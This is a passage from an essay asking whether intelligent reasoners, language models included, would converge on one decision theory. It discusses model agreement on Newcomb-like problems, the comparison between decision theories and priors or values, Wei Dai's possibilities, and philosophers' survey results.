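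Models also agree on many other philosophical questions. The philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a survey of professional philosophers' views. Most models often agreed with each other even where the philosophers did not, according to Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take*.

Kundu and colleagues measured how similarly five models answered four sets of questions. The models had similarity scores of at least 62% on Newcomb-like problems, moral choices and personality tests. Their answers matched much less often on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known correct answers. Some of this difference may come from the format, since models agree by chance more often when there are fewer answers to choose from. Still, the models' agreement on a question doesn't show that it has a correct answer or that they have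 found it.

Their answers can also depend on the wording. In another test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but took one when told to ignore what philosophers think. It may have been partly deferring to philosophers in the first case and to whoever wrote the instruction in the second, so neither answer is good evidence of what Fable would conclude after long reflection.

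An argument from a model would be better evidence than the answer it favors. If a model trained without any discussion of decision theory derived one-boxing, shared training text could not explain the result. If a model produced an argument that convinced two-boxers who had heard all the existing ones, people could judge the argument without trusting the model, as they can with a proof.

### Positions on convergence

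Some people expect intelligent reasoners to converge on much of decision theory. They find it hard to believe that a very intelligent agent would keep defecting against exact copies of itself. They compare decision theories to prior probabilities. People who start with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, but someone who assigns a possibility zero probability will never come to believe it. Similarly, decision theories might fall into a few classes, with convergence within each, and perhaps every mind that anyone builds will belong to the same class.

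This comparison is weaker than it looks. People with different priors converge because they update on the same observations, but seeing more outcomes of Newcomb's problem won't change the minds of one-boxers or two-boxers.

Others think a decision theory is more like a set of values, which an agent can keep however intelligent it becomes. They argue that a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would make itself cooperate with its future copies, but not with a twin too far away for any signal to reach. An EDT agent would make itself cooperate with both. So the two agents would still disagree about distant twins, even after each had improved itself by its own standards.

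People who expect convergence can accept this example. They reply that some disagreement in marginal cases is compatible with a great deal of structure, and that values aren't simply chosen either. Most people have only a rough idea of what they value, and they need reasoning, including reasoning about decisions, to make it precise. If that reasoning tends to converge, their values may too. This is a fair objection to treating values as arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the CDT and EDT agents would ever agree about the distant twin.

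As a precaution, some people who favour the comparison with values suggest trying to build AI systems that avoid acts that make sense only under a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and that help people think the question through.

Wei Dai lists six possibilities. In the first, there are facts about values and rationality that advanced civilizations tend to discover, and in the sixth, there are no facts about either. The possibilities in between include progressively fewer facts about values. In the fifth, there are still facts about what is rational but none about values. A person's reflection about values can then end almost anywhere, depending on details such as the order in which they encounter the arguments. Only in the sixth would an intelligent reasoner have no correct decision theory to find.

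Skalse's argument and the dispute over scoring both fit the sixth possibility, but they don't establish it. People could disagree about how to measure success even if one measure were right.

Dai's list omits a possibility between the fifth and the sixth. The conclusions people reach about decision theory could depend on the order in which they encounter the arguments, as Woodin's view of CH seems to have depended on which theorems came first. Intelligent reasoners could then each reach a stable view and still disagree.

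### What human disagreement shows

Sceptics about convergence often point to human disagreement. Well-informed people have argued for decades about what it means to "win" in Newcomb's problem, even though they understand each other's arguments. If a decisive argument existed, we might expect someone to have found it.

The obvious reply is that humans have not reflected much or well. Only a small number of people have worked on decision theory full time, and nobody can hold all the arguments in mind at once. Mathematics gives this reply some support, because a long failure to solve a problem can mean merely that the problem was hard for humans. People had failed for decades to solve many of the problems on djbinder's list, and then AI systems solved them in months. Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture themselves with more years.

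But most of those problems only lacked a proof, whereas decision theorists have plenty of arguments and reject each other's premises. Greater intelligence is much more likely to supply a missing argument than to make someone accept a premise she has already considered and rejected. The reply does show that we can't infer from fifty-seven years of debate that no decisive argument exists, but it gives little reason to expect one.

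It is also unclear which way better reflection would lead. Specialists in decision theory, who have presumably thought about Newcomb's problem more than anyone, mostly favour taking both boxes, as do many other philosophers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 47% of philosophers of language chose two boxes and 25% chose one, and that general philosophers of science split 51% to 26%. But more capable language models tend to be less favourable to causal decision theory, which recommends taking both.

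If careful reflection leads to a single answer, at least one of these groups is a poor guide to it. One-boxers can attribute philosophers' two-boxing to their teachers, and two-boxers can attribute language models' one-boxing to text from LessWrong. Both explanations may be partly right.
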